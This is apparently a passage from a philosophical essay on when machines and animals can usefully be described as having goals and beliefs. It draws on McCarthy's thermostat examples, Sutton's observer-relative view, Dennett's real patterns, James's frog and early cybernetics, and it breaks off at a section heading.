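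McCarthy argued in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* that concepts this vague can still support definite knowledge. Climbers definitely reached the summit of Mount Everest in 1953, although nobody can say exactly which rocks and ice belong to the mountain. He treated the goals of countries the same way. In 1990 the United States wanted Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait, and people correctly inferred from this that it would act to bring the withdrawal about. We need the phrase "the United States wants", though someone who knew enough about the individual decision makers might be able to do without it.

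### Criteria for a whole scheme of beliefs

McCarthy's second method addresses which beliefs a particular machine has. An observer who knows the machine's structure can write a scheme B(s, p) that specifies, for each internal state s and each sentence p, whether the machine believes p when it is in state s. A programmer could do this for the time-sharing system by finding out where it stores each user's quota. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one scheme for all machines, because the part of memory that holds a quota in one computer may hold something different in another.

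He therefore proposed what he called a second-order definition, which gives criteria for judging a whole scheme. The statement β(W, M, B) says that B is a good scheme of beliefs for machine M in world W. A good scheme ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, including false ones. The sentences are in the observer's language, and the machine need not store anything resembling them, so an observer can ascribe beliefs to a dog or a corporation without supposing that it uses English. McCarthy listed seven criteria:

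- **Consequences:** the beliefs include enough of the obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- **Reasonable change:** new beliefs follow from old ones or come from observation or communication, and the whole set does not change too rapidly.
- **Consistency:** the beliefs contradict each other as little as possible.
- **Rational action:** some beliefs express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine does what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour the scheme explains in this way, the better.
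- **Communication:** if the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless the scheme also gives it a goal that involves lying.
- **Introspection:** the scheme sometimes includes beliefs about the machine's own knowledge, for example that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
- **Economy:** if two schemes explain the same behaviour and internal changes, the one with fewer beliefs is better. A scheme that fits a family of machines is also better than one that fits a single machine.

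The rule about economy gives a stone no beliefs, because it never acts or changes and so leaves nothing for a belief to explain. The rule about rational action requires the observer to choose beliefs and goals together. If a machine turns on the heat in a warm room, the observer could say that it wants the room comfortable and wrongly believes the room is cold, or that it correctly believes the room is warm and wants it hotter. A working thermometer in the machine would count against the first explanation, because beliefs should come from observation.

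McCarthy wanted the criteria to stay fairly vague. In his draft notes *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy (1983) described a child who says of his dog, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child has no exact rule for when something has a belief, and if asked for one, he will be puzzled and then give wrong answers. He ascribes the belief because it explains more of his experience than either his memory of what the dog saw or his guess about what the dog will do next. McCarthy concluded that researchers should spend less effort on the boundaries of belief and instead study cases on which nearly everyone agrees, along with the links between beliefs, goals and actions.

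More than one scheme may satisfy the criteria. If several are reasonably good, McCarthy suggested ascribing only the beliefs that all of them include. He expected serious conflicts to be rare, and compared the problem to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker can seldom prove that a solution is the only one, but almost never finds two different solutions unless the message is very short. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) cited Claude Shannon's mathematical work on codes, which showed that a second sensible solution is extremely improbable when the key is much shorter than the message. McCarthy predicted that a reasonably elaborate robot would likewise have only one possible interpretation.

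He also sent Dennett two exceptions as puzzles. One is the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing), in a code that replaces each letter with another. "Mort" could also be decoded as "fort" (strong), because m occurs nowhere else in the sentence and f does not occur at all. The rest stays the same, so the ambiguity is small. The comparison gives some reason to expect a single scheme for a complicated machine, whose behaviour is like a long message, but much less reason to expect one for a thermostat.

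### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy's simplest scheme ascribes three possible beliefs to a thermostat: the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. The thermostat believes the room is too cold at temperatures where it turns the heat on, too hot at temperatures where it turns the heat off, and OK at temperatures in between. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. The scheme ascribes no beliefs about anything else, including the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

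This scheme satisfies the criteria that apply. The beliefs do not conflict, they come from observation, and they lead to actions that serve the goal. The other criteria do not apply because the thermostat does no reasoning, makes no assertions and has no beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy conceded that the ascription brings only "modest intellectual benefit", but noted that the same scheme fits thermostats that measure and represent temperature in entirely different ways. Someone who replaces a metal strip with an electronic sensor needs a new mechanistic description but can keep the three beliefs and the goal.

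The scheme does not fully determine what the furnace does, since the furnace may be burning or idle while the thermostat believes the room is OK. McCarthy (1986) remarked in *Concepts Defined via Approximate Theories* that useful theories of action typically leave more than one outcome open even when the system they approximate allows only one. McCarthy also offered a second scheme, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He was unsure which scheme was better, but preferred the second for considering errors in the thermometer. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the second scheme lets the observer say that the thermostat believes the room is at 20 °C when it is at 18 °C.

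The philosopher John Searle ridiculed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and being told that it had three. Searle thought that any account of the mind had to explain why people have beliefs and thermostats don't. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that he ascribed beliefs to all machinery, including telephones and light switches. He argued that an observer should ascribe beliefs only when that is the best way to express what somebody knows, as it sometimes is with thermostats. For example, he imagined telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", so that it turns off the furnace.

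A child who knows only that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 °C would expect the furnace to keep burning in a cold room. If the child also knows that the candle has made the thermostat falsely believe the room is warm, the child can correctly predict that the furnace will stop. McCarthy also compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to describe empty sets and single objects, but leaving out 0 and 1 would spoil the system for everything else.

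Searle could accept that ascribing beliefs to the thermostat helps the child and still deny that the thermostat believes anything, just as sailors can navigate by treating the sun as if it went round the earth. In his 1983 notes, McCarthy rules out this reply by claiming that things have mental properties only in the sense that people can usefully ascribe them. His 1979 paper doesn't need so strong a claim. There, he treats ascribing beliefs to the thermostat as legitimate even though an engineer has little use for doing so. If having a belief is only a matter of usefulness, it becomes unclear why the ascription is legitimate for that engineer.

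### The stuck valve and the cut wires

McCarthy took a more practical example from his own house, where thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another turned the furnace on and off to keep the water at the right temperature. When it became too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat falsely believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat falsely believed that the water was too cold. Each possibility would have suggested a problem with a different sensor. Neither was correct, because a controller had tried to shut off the water but couldn't due to a stuck valve.

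For someone making a repair, a false belief suggests a faulty sensor, while a true belief followed by a failed attempt suggests a fault in whatever carries out the command. The householder could sort the possible faults this way without knowing how any of the parts worked, though a plumber had to find the stuck valve. An engineer could have listed the sensors, wires and valves without mentioning beliefs.

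Ascribing beliefs and goals to the system was more useful for suggesting an improvement. The system couldn't stop the water and didn't know that it couldn't, so it couldn't report the failure or adapt to it. The family adapted instead, by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy remarked that the system was physically capable of doing the same but lacked the knowledge and the will. He concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report any failures and adjust to them. He thought one was worth designing, since plumbers were becoming more expensive and microcomputers cheaper.

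McCarthy then imagined a thermostat after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. It no longer controls the room's temperature, so a prediction from its goal alone would fail. McCarthy still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this could help with the repair. If it knows the room is too cold and the furnace stays off, its signal is not reaching the furnace, and the repairer should check the connection before replacing the thermostat. Here McCarthy disagrees with Sutton, whose repairman has no use for the thermostat's goal.

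McCarthy justified ascribing beliefs and goals to machines by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a collection of parts. Both descriptions can refer to the same object, but only the first implies that the object is failing to do something it is supposed to do.

### Robots in the Game of Life

A householder ascribes beliefs to a heating system partly because he doesn't know how it works. To find out whether complete knowledge would make such ascriptions unnecessary, McCarthy imagined robots that know all the physics of their world.

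The robots live in the Game of Life, a game without players invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of an endless grid of square cells, each either on or off, which all follow the same rule at every step. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An isolated horizontal row of three "on" cells therefore becomes a vertical row at the next step and a horizontal row again at the one after. Conway and the programmer Bill Gosper had shown that much larger patterns can work as general-purpose computers and make copies of themselves. McCarthy supposed that somebody had programmed several such patterns to study their world, communicate, and pursue goals in cooperation or competition with one another.

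Each robot can know the rule and have a record of how the whole world began. It can then simulate as much of the world's history as it likes, but more slowly than that history happens, so it never catches up with the present. To predict a single cell 1,000 steps ahead, a robot may need the present state of about four million cells, because an influence can spread by one cell in every direction at each step. Updating them one at a time would take about 1.3 billion calculations, each of which takes the robot many steps because it is itself a pattern of cells.

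Better mathematics cannot always remove this obstacle. Suppose a method could quickly predict the future of any pattern. Someone could then build a robot that uses the method to predict its own next action and does something else. The prediction would be wrong, so no such method exists. McCarthy only sketched this argument, but said a detailed proof would resemble Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will stop. Some patterns are still easy to predict, including those that never change and small ones that glide across the grid.

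McCarthy then claimed, "without any idea of how to give a mathematical proof", that a successful robot would need to ascribe purposes and beliefs to the others and predict their reactions by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals. The argument about simulation shows that a robot needs some shorter way to predict its rivals, but not that this way has to involve goals. A robot might learn a simple mechanistic rule from experience, such as that rivals of a certain shape always turn left at an obstacle. Or it might obtain a rival's program and run that directly, without simulating the millions of cells that carry it out.

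Chess gives McCarthy's claim some support. A chess program assumes that its opponent will choose strong replies, rather than simulating the opponent's brain or circuits. This amounts to ascribing the goal of winning to the opponent, and it lets the program plan against opponents it has never played. Mechanistic rules learned from one opponent might fail against the next. But this shows only that ascribing a goal can work well in a contest with fixed rules, whereas McCarthy claimed that robots with many different goals would have to ascribe goals.

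A designer could build the robots' psychology into them, or they could learn it from experience and teach it to one another. They could also discover by experiment how robots are made, or derive the laws of robot behaviour from physics and their record of how the world began. They would need that record because the same physics allows infinitely many kinds of robot.

McCarthy wrote that people are in a harder position because we do not know the fundamental physics of our world and could not measure its initial state precisely even if we did. He took the example to suggest that much of the human mind's structure is not an accident of evolution, and that anything able to solve such problems must have a similar structure. The example would not support that conclusion if robots could succeed with mechanistic shortcuts.

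## How having a goal depends on what the observer wants to know

When McCarthy's house overheated, he looked for the fault by asking what each thermostat believed. Sutton thinks that a repairman has to understand a thermostat through its mechanism, and that for the repairman it therefore has no goal. His argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a system has a goal depends on the relation between the system and an observer, and not on the system alone.
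2. A system has a goal for an observer if the observer can predict and control it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.
3. A home-owner gets more use from knowing that a thermostat keeps the temperature constant. An engineer designing a thermostat, or a repairman fixing one, gets more use from knowing how it works.
4. The thermostat therefore has a goal for the home-owner and none for the engineer or the repairman.

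Sutton's claim that usefulness decides whether a thermostat has a goal is open to dispute, even though home-owners and engineers do find different descriptions of it useful. A map of bus routes is useful to a passenger and useless to a pilot, but the buses run regardless of who finds the map useful. Sutton says little to defend the claim, except that questions about whether a system "really" has a goal seem deep and confusing until one accepts it.

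His other example is a chess computer. A weak player who knows nothing about the program can best understand it as trying to checkmate him. If the program does not look very far ahead, the programmer may predict it better from its mechanism, and so beat it. For example, if the programmer knows that it counts the pieces after three moves, he can leave a rook undefended as bait.

The home-owner and the repairman want to know different things, whereas the weak player and the programmer both want to know the next move but differ in what they already know. The observer's computing power also matters. If the program examined millions of positions before each move, its author would know the procedure but couldn't carry it out in his head, so he too would have to ask what a strong player would do.

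Even when the program's author can follow its procedure, he can still describe it as having a goal. For example, "It wants to have the most pieces three moves from now" predicts that the program will take the rook. Unlike the weak player, the author also knows which goal to ascribe.

### Three ways to read the argument

On a subjective reading, there are no facts about goals apart from observers. Saying that a thermostat has a goal is like saying that a landscape is beautiful, so neither the home-owner nor the engineer can be wrong about it.

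On a relative reading, whether a system has a goal is a fact that depends on the observer's purpose, knowledge and computing power, just as whether a shop is near depends on whether someone is driving or walking. Observers can therefore be wrong. A homeowner who thinks a furnace timer is trying to keep the house warm will make bad predictions once somebody opens a window, so the timer doesn't have that goal for him, even if he believes it does.

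On a realist reading, whether a system has a goal is an ordinary fact, and the usefulness of describing it as having one is only evidence of that fact. A neighbour who sees smoke infers that a house is on fire. A firefighter inside doesn't need the smoke as evidence, but the house is still on fire. Likewise, an engineer might have no use for describing a thermostat as having a goal, even though it has one.

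A similar question arises when biologists say that an organism is trying to do something. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) asks whether such statements report objective facts, express a human bias or serve as a useful heuristic for investigation. They could be useful under any of the three readings of Sutton, so their usefulness alone doesn't show which reading is right.

Sutton's words fit the relative reading best. He writes that having a goal is "not really a property of the system itself", which rules out the realist reading. But he also explains understanding as prediction and control, and an observer can check whether a description improves those. The word "stance" sounds more subjective, since people can take a stance towards anything. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which develops a mathematical framework for describing the same system both mechanistically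 and as an agent, also treats the stance as an optional perspective. An observer who chooses a perspective still can't decide how well it predicts.

In an April 2001 note on subjective knowledge, Sutton argued that we know only our own experience directly, and that the physical world is a hypothesis we use to explain it. If so, the metal and mercury in a thermostat are also part of a description that observers find useful, and goals depend on observers no more than mechanisms do. This would remove the 2016 essay's contrast between having a goal and being a property of the system itself.

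### What a repairman needs to know

Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C lets the room reach 26 °C before it turns off the heat. Its metal strip is bending exactly as a strip of that shape should. Someone who knew only the mechanism could predict the 26 °C but would have no reason to call it a fault. A repairman has to know what temperature the thermostat is meant to keep before he can call it broken, and an engineer has to know this before choosing parts for one. When McCarthy was looking for his stuck valve, he considered the system's beliefs as well as its goal.

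Sutton could reply that his test is comparative. The repairman notices the fault from the outcome, but most of his work is finding it, and for that he uses the mechanism. But then whether the thermostat has a goal changes with each question he asks. It would have a goal while he checked whether it worked, lose it when he opened the cover, and regain it when he tested the repair. It makes sense for the repairman to change descriptions at each stage, but it is strange to say that the thermostat gains and loses a goal as he does so.

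A better reply is that knowing what something is for differs from crediting it with a goal. A carpenter has to know that people sit on chairs before he can call one broken, but nobody thinks the chair is trying to hold anyone up. The repairman's job therefore shows only that the thermostat has a function, which its makers and owners gave it. To argue that it has a goal, we would have to point to something it does that a chair doesn't, such as running the furnace longer when somebody opens a window.

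The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to keep both descriptions. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which people can explain a system that processes information. The table applies these levels to the thermostat.

| Level | What it explains | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | What the system does, and why | It keeps the room near 20 °C, so that people are comfortable |
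| Representation and algorithm | How it represents information, and the procedure it follows | Heat on at 19 °C, off at 21 °C, no change in between |
| Implementation | The physical parts that carry out the procedure | A metal strip, a mercury switch and wires |

Replacing a thermostat's metal strip with an electronic sensor changes only the implementation. Installing a controller that starts heating before the evening cold changes the procedure as well, but not the purpose. Marr thought people need all three levels (purpose, procedure and implementation) to understand such a system fully. He compared studying vision through nerve cells alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

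Sutton appeals to Marr in a list of fourteen principles about intelligence. The first is that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximizing an expected total of reward. He explains that readers can take "is" in his principles to mean "is well thought of as", in the sense of Marr's levels. Marr supports the idea that different descriptions of one system answer different questions, but his levels do not exclude one another. An engineer can explain a thermostat's mercury switch without denying that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C, whereas Sutton concludes that the thermostat has no goal for the engineer.

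Marr also uses "computational" differently from McCarthy. Marr's computational theory covers what a system does and why, while the procedure belongs to the level below. McCarthy's "computational part" of an ability includes the procedure, since he wrote about calling computational procedures intelligent.

### How knowledge could make intelligence disappear

When Sutton joins his argument to McCarthy's definition of intelligence, whether a system is intelligent also comes to depend on the observer. Suppose a woman keeps losing to a chess program. For her, it has the goal of checkmating her king. She then studies its code until she can work out its next move more easily from the procedure than by asking what a good player would do. By Sutton's test, the program no longer has a goal for her. Without a goal, it cannot have the ability to achieve one, so it is no longer intelligent for her either,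 even though it would play the same moves as before.

McCarthy didn't use the word this way, since he called even well-understood programs "somewhat intelligent".

Suppose an observer knew the state of every particle and could instantly calculate what would happen next. This observer would predict people from physics, and considering their goals would never improve the predictions. For such an observer, nobody would have a goal or be intelligent.

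Sutton could accept this and say that "intelligent" is a word for observers who cannot calculate everything. But then the woman and her neighbour might disagree about whether the program is intelligent just because she has read its code, even though they agree about how well it plays and what it can do.

He could also specify who the observer is. "Visible" usually means visible to the naked eye, and "intelligent" could mean intelligent to an ordinary person who hasn't studied the mechanism. The program would then stay intelligent while its owner read the code. But the definition would depend on what ordinary people know and can calculate, and therefore on human intelligence. McCarthy's imaginary questioner had asked for a definition that doesn't.

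### Dennett's Martians

Dennett faced the same difficulty about beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested imagining Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street as moving particles and can calculate days in advance which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. If having beliefs depends on an observer's need to ascribe them, people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

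In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) rejected as intolerable the idea that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, though he admitted that some of his earlier writing had invited this reading. He argued that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. It would work on people even if cleverer observers, such as his imagined Martians, never tried it.

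He also argued that the Martians would miss something. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 General Motors shares, they can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they may not notice that he could have dialled and spoken in countless other ways, or that another broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett compared this to failing to understand an engine because you don't realize that different devices would work in its spark plug sockets.

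In another of Dennett's examples, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after a telephone call. They hear Mrs. Gardner asking her husband whether he is bringing the boss to dinner and telling him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many other details, such as that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. It cannot understand how the human made the prediction with so little information.

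These examples show that the Martians could overlook a pattern, but not that their predictions would be incomplete. A Martian could repeat the calculation with different finger movements, then with a different broker, and correctly predict the effect on the market each time. But it would miss the generalization that all these cases involve an order for 500 shares. McCarthy ascribed beliefs even to a program whose listing he had, partly to capture such generalizations.

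Dennett noticed that the Martian in the contest already has the concepts it is supposed to lack, because it treats its human opponent as somebody who wants to win. He concluded that beings who observe, predict and communicate have to regard at least themselves as having beliefs and desires. If he is right, even an observer who can calculate everyone else's behaviour would have to see itself as having goals. McCarthy's example of a robot that defies predictions of its own next action gives some reason to agree.

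### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone uses them

To say that the Martians miss a pattern, we need an account of when a pattern is really there. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) based one on the length of descriptions. He used six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program produced them by starting from a row of five black squares and changing some of the dots at random. The squares are still visible in five of the pictures, but in the sixth so many dots were changed that nothing remains of them.

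Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly perfect picture takes fewer bits to send as a rule (ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black, ten white and so on) and a list of exceptions. The rule is short, and ten bits are enough to identify any dot, so nine exceptions take only 90 bits. The sixth picture has too many exceptions for the rule to save any bits.

By Dennett's criterion, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People see the squares easily because their eyes detect edges. If somebody converted a noisy picture into a string of digits and letters, hardly anyone would notice the regularity, but it would still be there.

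A record of a room's temperature through the winter is easier to compress if a thermostat has kept the room between 19 °C and 21 °C, and it is just as easy to compress after an engineer has looked inside the thermostat. Similarly, reading a chess program's code doesn't make its moves any less regular.

Dennett describes a chess player built from cells in the Game of Life, the world in which McCarthy placed his robots. He cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing a general-purpose computer would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. An observer could find the next chess move by applying the rule to all those cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew how to read the pattern could instead work out White's best move in their head and predict that White would play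 it. This would be riskier, because the program might play badly or a stray group of cells might break it. Dennett accepts that physical predictions are more reliable than intentional ones, but says they usually require too much calculation to be practical.

But the observer who runs the rule also has a very short description. If the game lasts 300,000 steps, the starting state and the rule reproduce every cell at every step, and take up about one 300,000th of the space of the full record. The goal-based description is shorter still, but it reproduces only the moves. Which description is better therefore depends on whether someone wants to predict cells or moves and how much calculation they can do, as well as on length.

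The same data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behavior much better than chance, and neither is more reliable in the long run, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks that in such a case no deeper fact makes one of them right, and that the choice between the patterns is up to the observer.

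### Whether Dennett rescues Sutton's view or replaces it

On Dennett's view, people still have goals when a Martian calculates their movements, and a chess program does not become less intelligent when somebody reads its code. This avoids the worst consequence of Sutton's argument, but Sutton can accept it only by giving up his conclusion that having a goal depends on the observer. He would have to say that the thermostat has a goal the engineer has no use for, rather than that it has no goal for the engineer. His remarks about usefulness would then be good advice about which description to choose, a choice that Dennett agrees depends on the observer, but they would no longer explain what it is to have a goal. Sutton could still keep his comparison between outcomes and mechanisms.

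Dennett's criterion, that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data, doesn't distinguish goals from other regularities. A thermostat's switching rule shortens the record of its behaviour, but the rule can be stated without mentioning a goal. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes judging a pattern by whether a short program could interpret the physical system as having it. In the Game of Life, one short rule for reading groups of cells as chess moves would meet this standard. If the observer had to write a separate entry for every move, the chess would come from the list of entries, and almost any large group of changing cells could be read as chess in the same way.

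In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that people may legitimately ascribe beliefs and desires only when doing so unifies facts that no single mechanistic description unifies. The condition is a matter of degree. It excludes cases where one mechanism accounts for the whole pattern and favours cases where thousands of different mechanisms contribute to it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies the idea to an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of that behaviour and nothing else.

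Bennett's condition depends on the system, not on what the observer knows, and it gives different results from Sutton's for both kinds of observer. A simple thermostat fails the condition even for a home-owner who has never looked inside, because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. The animal satisfies it even for a biologist who has traced every chemical reaction in its body.

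## What makes a system easier to predict by its goals or by its parts

An observer asking the same kind of question about both can find a goal-based description useful for a frog but not for an air bubble, so some of the difference must lie in the systems themselves. James used this pair to explain that difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

### The bubble and the frog

If someone blows air into the bottom of a pail of water, we could say poetically that the bubbles long to rejoin the atmosphere, and we would correctly predict that they rise. But under an inverted jar, as in James's example, they stay trapped, although a short detour down to the rim would free them. A frog under the jar also swims straight up at first, but when it meets the glass, it explores until it gets around the rim.

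"It rises until something blocks it" describes the bubble with or without the jar, but wrongly predicts that the frog will suffocate under the jar. "It is trying to reach the air" describes the frog in both cases, but gives the wrong prediction for the bubble under the jar. Without the jar, both descriptions give the same prediction, so someone who had only seen open water would have no evidence for preferring either.

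James draws the same contrast between iron filings and Romeo. If a card covers a magnet, the filings press against the card and never go around it, whereas Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Sutton, who took his account of purpose from James, notes that AI researchers call Romeo's method "generate and test", in which a system tries something, checks the result and tries something else if the first attempt fails.

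A goal-based description of the frog lets us predict that it will get out, but not where it will pass the rim or how many attempts it will need. To predict its position after ten seconds, we would have to know how it explores.

James took pursuing future ends, and choosing the means to them, as the mark of a mind. If a frog is trapped under a glass, we can predict its escape from its goal without settling whether it has a mind. James reports that the physiologist Goltz removed frogs' cerebral hemispheres and found that they often still escaped. Goltz inferred that a frog's intellectual power doesn't reside in the hemispheres. Someone else might infer that escaping requires little intellect, but the goal-based prediction works equally well on either view.

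### Many starting points, one end

A system that reaches the same end by varied routes is easier to predict because we can ignore where it started. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car on its way to a football stadium. The car has to arrive from arbitrary starting places and through varying traffic to show that it is heading there by itself, because one successful trip is not enough evidence.

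Suppose the car is equally likely to start from any of 1,024 streets. Recording the starting street takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. If the car always ends up at the stadium, we can predict its final position without any of those bits.

Samengo argues that observers can ascribe a goal whenever many starting states lead to a much smaller set of final states. This standard is broad enough to include a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever on the side it is released. But she adds that observers actually ascribe goals only when they see no evident source of the order, or when the source would take too much effort to represent. Gravity and friction explain the marble, but nobody could keep track of everything in a dog's brain, so it is simpler to say that the dog wants to bury its bone. McCarthy likewise ascribed beliefs to programs that would take too long to simulate.

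A hidden mechanism can also make a goal-based description unreliable. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. The gas gradually collects on the left, which someone who can't see the demon could predict by supposing that the gas wants to shrink. Samengo then imagines that the demon takes weekends off and leaves the door open. The gas spreads out again, and the observer has to add an exception. With enough exceptions, describing the demon becomes easier than describing the gas by its goal.

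### Changing the route or the machinery

When two descriptions lead to the same predictions in ordinary conditions, we can compare them by changing the conditions. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, considers an animal that seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. Suppose it makes a certain movement whenever it detects a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually takes the animal to safety, so it's unclear whether we need to mention escape.

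Bennett proposes giving the animal evidence of a leopard other than its smell, and putting it in situations where escaping requires a different movement. He would allow it several trials, since it may have to learn. If it still escapes, the goal-based description covers cases that the rule linking the smell to one movement misses. If it responds only to the smell, and always with the same movement, Bennett prefers the rule, because mechanistic concepts are more basic and apply more widely.

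Physiologists had already tried something similar by changing the animal's body. According to James, a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, the frog often wiped the spot with its left foot instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery would have moved only the right stump, just as a shotgun's trigger fires only its own barrel. Sometimes the stump did just move through the air. Predicting that the frog will remove the acid is therefore right in some trials, while predicting that its right leg will make a wiping motion is right in others. James reported the argument without saying whether the evidence justified it.

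### How the 1943 paper classed purposeful behaviour

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* explains that the device had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. If an aircraft flies at 100 metres a second and the shell takes ten seconds to reach it, the gunner has to aim a kilometre ahead of it.

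This work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which Wiener and Bigelow wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* classified behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input, without considering the object's internal structure. It first distinguished active behaviour, for which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown object.

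"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock is not purposeful because its movement has no specific final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, since someone can fire it at random.

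They then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal can change it along the way. A target-seeking torpedo can turn when its target turns. A snake striking at a frog moves too quickly for its eyes to guide the strike once it has begun, so it misses if the frog jumps away in time. The goal-based prediction that each will hit its target is therefore more reliable for the torpedo than for the snake.

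Some behaviour that uses feedback also involves prediction. An amoeba moves toward the current position of whatever attracts it, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. To predict what the cat will do, we therefore need to know the mouse's speed and direction as well as its position. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires two predictions, one for the path of the target and one for the path of the stone.

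The philosopher Richard Taylor argued early on, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), that the definitions include too much. Under the definition of behaviour he criticized, even a motionless object "behaves" if other things move around it. And if a clock happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve, it reaches a final condition that correlates with an event, so it would seem to have had a purpose after all.

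*Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* extends Rosenblueth and Wiener's classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel.

If a worn part caused Taylor's clock to break down, starting it a week earlier would probably have made it stop on a different date, which counts against saying that its goal was to stop on the original date. The compass needle is a harder case, because it swings back to north whichever way we push it. But one simple law of magnetism predicts its response to every push, so we gain little by saying that it is trying to point north. Returning to the same state does not by itself make a goal-based description more useful than a mechanistic one.

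### Corrections that overshoot

Feedback can also prevent a system from reaching its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light. If it turns too far, it has to turn back, and if each correction overshoots by more than the last, it misses the light.

A simplified version shows why the goal alone is not enough to predict the result. Suppose the machine is a distance e to the right of a stationary target, and each correction moves it k × e to the left. Its new distance is

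e′ = (1 − k) × e.

A negative distance means that the machine is to the left of the target. Starting from 10 centimetres, three machines with different values of k move as follows:

| Size of correction | Start | After one correction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| k = 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| k = 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |

All three machines always move in the direction of the target. Each gets closer only if its k is between 0 and 2, so we have to know something about the mechanism to predict that the third one will fail.

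Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient tries to drink, the hand carrying the glass swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. The water spills, although we would predict from the patient's goal that they would drink it. The resemblance led the researchers to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This explanation still includes the goal, because the goal determines which movements count as errors.

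James argued that psychologists have to study the brain to explain why exhaustion weakens recall, or why a fever can bring back things a person forgot long ago. Saying only that the mind has a power to recall past events doesn't explain either effect.

Someone who wants to build a system also needs to know its mechanism. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that a human eye registers an image with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, all working at once, while a television system of their day scanned it point by point. An engineer who knows only that a robot must find its way by sight still has to choose between such methods. Although Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, they expected engineers to use metal parts and vacuum tubes rather than proteins to build robots that behave like animals.

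### Behaviour fitted to an outcome

A goal-based description is most useful when it works in cases nobody has tried yet. A system's history can give us reason to expect that it will. Engineers test heating controllers and reject those that leave the house cold. An animal repeats what has brought it food, and natural selection preserves behaviour that helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. Training adjusts neural networks in a similar way. In each case, the outcome has influenced which behaviour remains, so we can often predict the behaviour from the outcome without knowing the mechanism.

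This is a good reason only in conditions similar to those that shaped the behaviour. A controller tested in ordinary houses may fail in a greenhouse. Useful behaviour can also come from a simple mechanism, as James noted about plant growth and digestion. We can infer from its usefulness that a goal-based description will often work, but the mechanism determines where that description fails.

### A candle beside the thermostat

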